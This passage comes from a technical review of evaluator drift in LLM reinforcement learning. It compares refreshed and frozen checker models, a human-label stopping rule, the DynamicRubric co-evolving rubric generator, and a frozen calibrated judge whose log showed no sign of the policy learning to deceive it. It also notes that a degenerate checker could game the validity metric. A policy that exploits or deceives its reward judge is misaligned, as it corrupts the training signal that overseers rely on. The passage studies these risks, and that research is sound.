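| Frozen starting model | end | 61.3% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 0.454 |
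| Fixed 27-billion-parameter model | selected | 73.1% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.471 |
| Fixed 27-billion-parameter model | end | 72.4% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 0.459 |

Refreshing the checker beat freezing it by 11 points on the hard criteria at the selected checkpoint. The advantage was much smaller on HealthBench and RubricBench, and there was almost no difference on CheckEval. By the end of training, the frozen checker produced the better CheckEval score.

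The results with the larger fixed checker do not support the claim that refreshing is necessary. This checker nearly matched the refreshed copy on the hard criteria and did better on RubricBench and CheckEval, but on HealthBench it left the judge below its starting accuracy. Performance with the larger checker also fell little between the selected checkpoint and the end of training, so a stronger evaluator may provide stability that a copy of the policy does not. The study did not test refresh intervals between every step and never.

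### A stopping rule with human labels

The share of the refreshed checker's grades that exactly matched the human labels rose from 21.5% to 48.2% by step 130, then fell to 36.0% by step 200. Over those last 70 steps, the checker's accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising while its scores on the other benchmarks fell.

Liu and colleagues therefore choose a checkpoint with a measure that combines the two roles, called Pairwise Advantage Validity:

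$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the judge's accuracy, and $e$ is the checker's average error divided by four, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The error counts twice because training compares pairs of answers, and a mistake in either grade can distort the comparison. The labels affect only the choice of checkpoint, so this anchor limits the damage from drift but does not correct the reward.

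For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, $V$ peaked at step 130, where the judge had improved on all four outside benchmarks. Choosing a checkpoint by the judge's accuracy alone would have led to step 180, where the judge had improved on only two. The measure mattered less for Gemma-4-E4B-it, where both rules chose step 160, and for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was almost as good at the end of training as at its selected checkpoint.

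The formula can also give a useless checker a high score. A checker that gave every judgment full marks would provide no training signal, but its average error would be only the judge's average error rate. At step 130 the judge was correct on 77.6% of criteria when each prompt counted equally, so this checker's $V$ would be about 0.76. The real checker's $V$ was 0.742, partly because unreadable grades counted as the worst possible error. $V$ can rise just because the judge improves, so it needs a companion test of whether the checker ranks better judgments above worse ones for the same prompt.

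The checker's exact-match rate alone also does not show that refreshing made the checker more skilful, because the judgments it graded had changed too by step 130, and Liu and colleagues did not have later checkers grade the old judgments.

### Updating the evaluator as answers become more alike

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives another reason to update an evaluator. As in the self-rewarding loop, the policy's answers become closer in quality as it improves, so broad criteria such as clarity no longer separate them.

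DynamicRubric uses three separate copies of a model. The policy writes eight answers, a generator reads them and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a frozen verifier applies each criterion to each answer. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The generator trains on the policy's latest answers but is never refreshed by copying the policy's weights.

Two rewards train the generator. The first favours criteria that separate the answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion contributes $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 when four of eight answers meet it and zero when all do. This reward would be the same if every yes became a no, so it cannot identify the better answers. The second reward ties the criteria to quality by applying them to a separate list of answers already ranked by quality, which the generator does not see when it writes the criteria.

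On six tests of preference judgments, the full method averaged 58.1%, compared with 56.9% without the anchor reward, 52.7% without the separation reward, and 37.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B generator. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the anchor. Some of the gain probably came from fewer ties. On one test, the untrained generator chose the better of two answers 36.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, as would happen if ties counted as errors. On one test with longer lists, the share of correct top choices rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure that credits the whole ranking rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

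Training with DynamicRubric also improved the policies. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% when a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria without seeing the answers. This comparison supports tailoring criteria to the answers, but it does not isolate the effect of updating the evaluator during training.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the generator after one round on either the new policy's answers or more answers from the original policy. Training on the new answers produced the better evaluator. They then continued training the policy with either the old generator or the updated one, and the updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing and conversation tests. However, the updated generator had also received more training. Comparing it with the generator trained equally long on old answers would show how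 much the policy benefits from fresh examples.

DynamicRubric runs for a preset number of rounds and has no stopping rule like the one in RecurSE. Its developers have used it to train a model that handles tens of millions of requests a day in WeChat Search. They plan to renew the ranked answers as their goals change. This would move the anchor too, but people outside the training loop could control how it moves.

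### Logging the reward against the truth

A stopping rule needs a measure of whether the reward is still reliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) recorded one throughout training. They describe two released models whose judges are closely tied to the policy. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as the reward model, and Kimi K2 uses self-critique to compare answers in pairs. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

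Agnihotri and Kapoor's own judge is a fixed 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then froze both the model and the adjustment. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with 256 answers per step. A program checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key, but the results did not affect the reward. The hidden-anchor audit described earlier applies the same principle to separate test questions.

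The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout the run, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for a judge built on the same base model but read through its ordinary token probabilities. A steady offset does little harm, because GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same prompt. A growing gap would be more worrying, but fairly small changes would show up in the log. With 2,560 answers over ten steps, the standard error of measured accuracy is about one percentage point if the answers are independent, and nearly three if answers to the same problem always succeed or fail together.

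The policy's score on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and a random reward gave 72.8%. Each reward had only one run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's employer built the judge, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Still, the result shows that a frozen evaluator can remain useful for at least 100 steps.

On harder problems, the same judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked most correct answers above incorrect ones. It accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to deceive it. The judge went from slightly underconfident to overconfident when the mix of problems changed, while its weights stayed the same. A log for a refreshed evaluator therefore needs to separate problems by difficulty, or a harder batch could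 look like evaluator drift.
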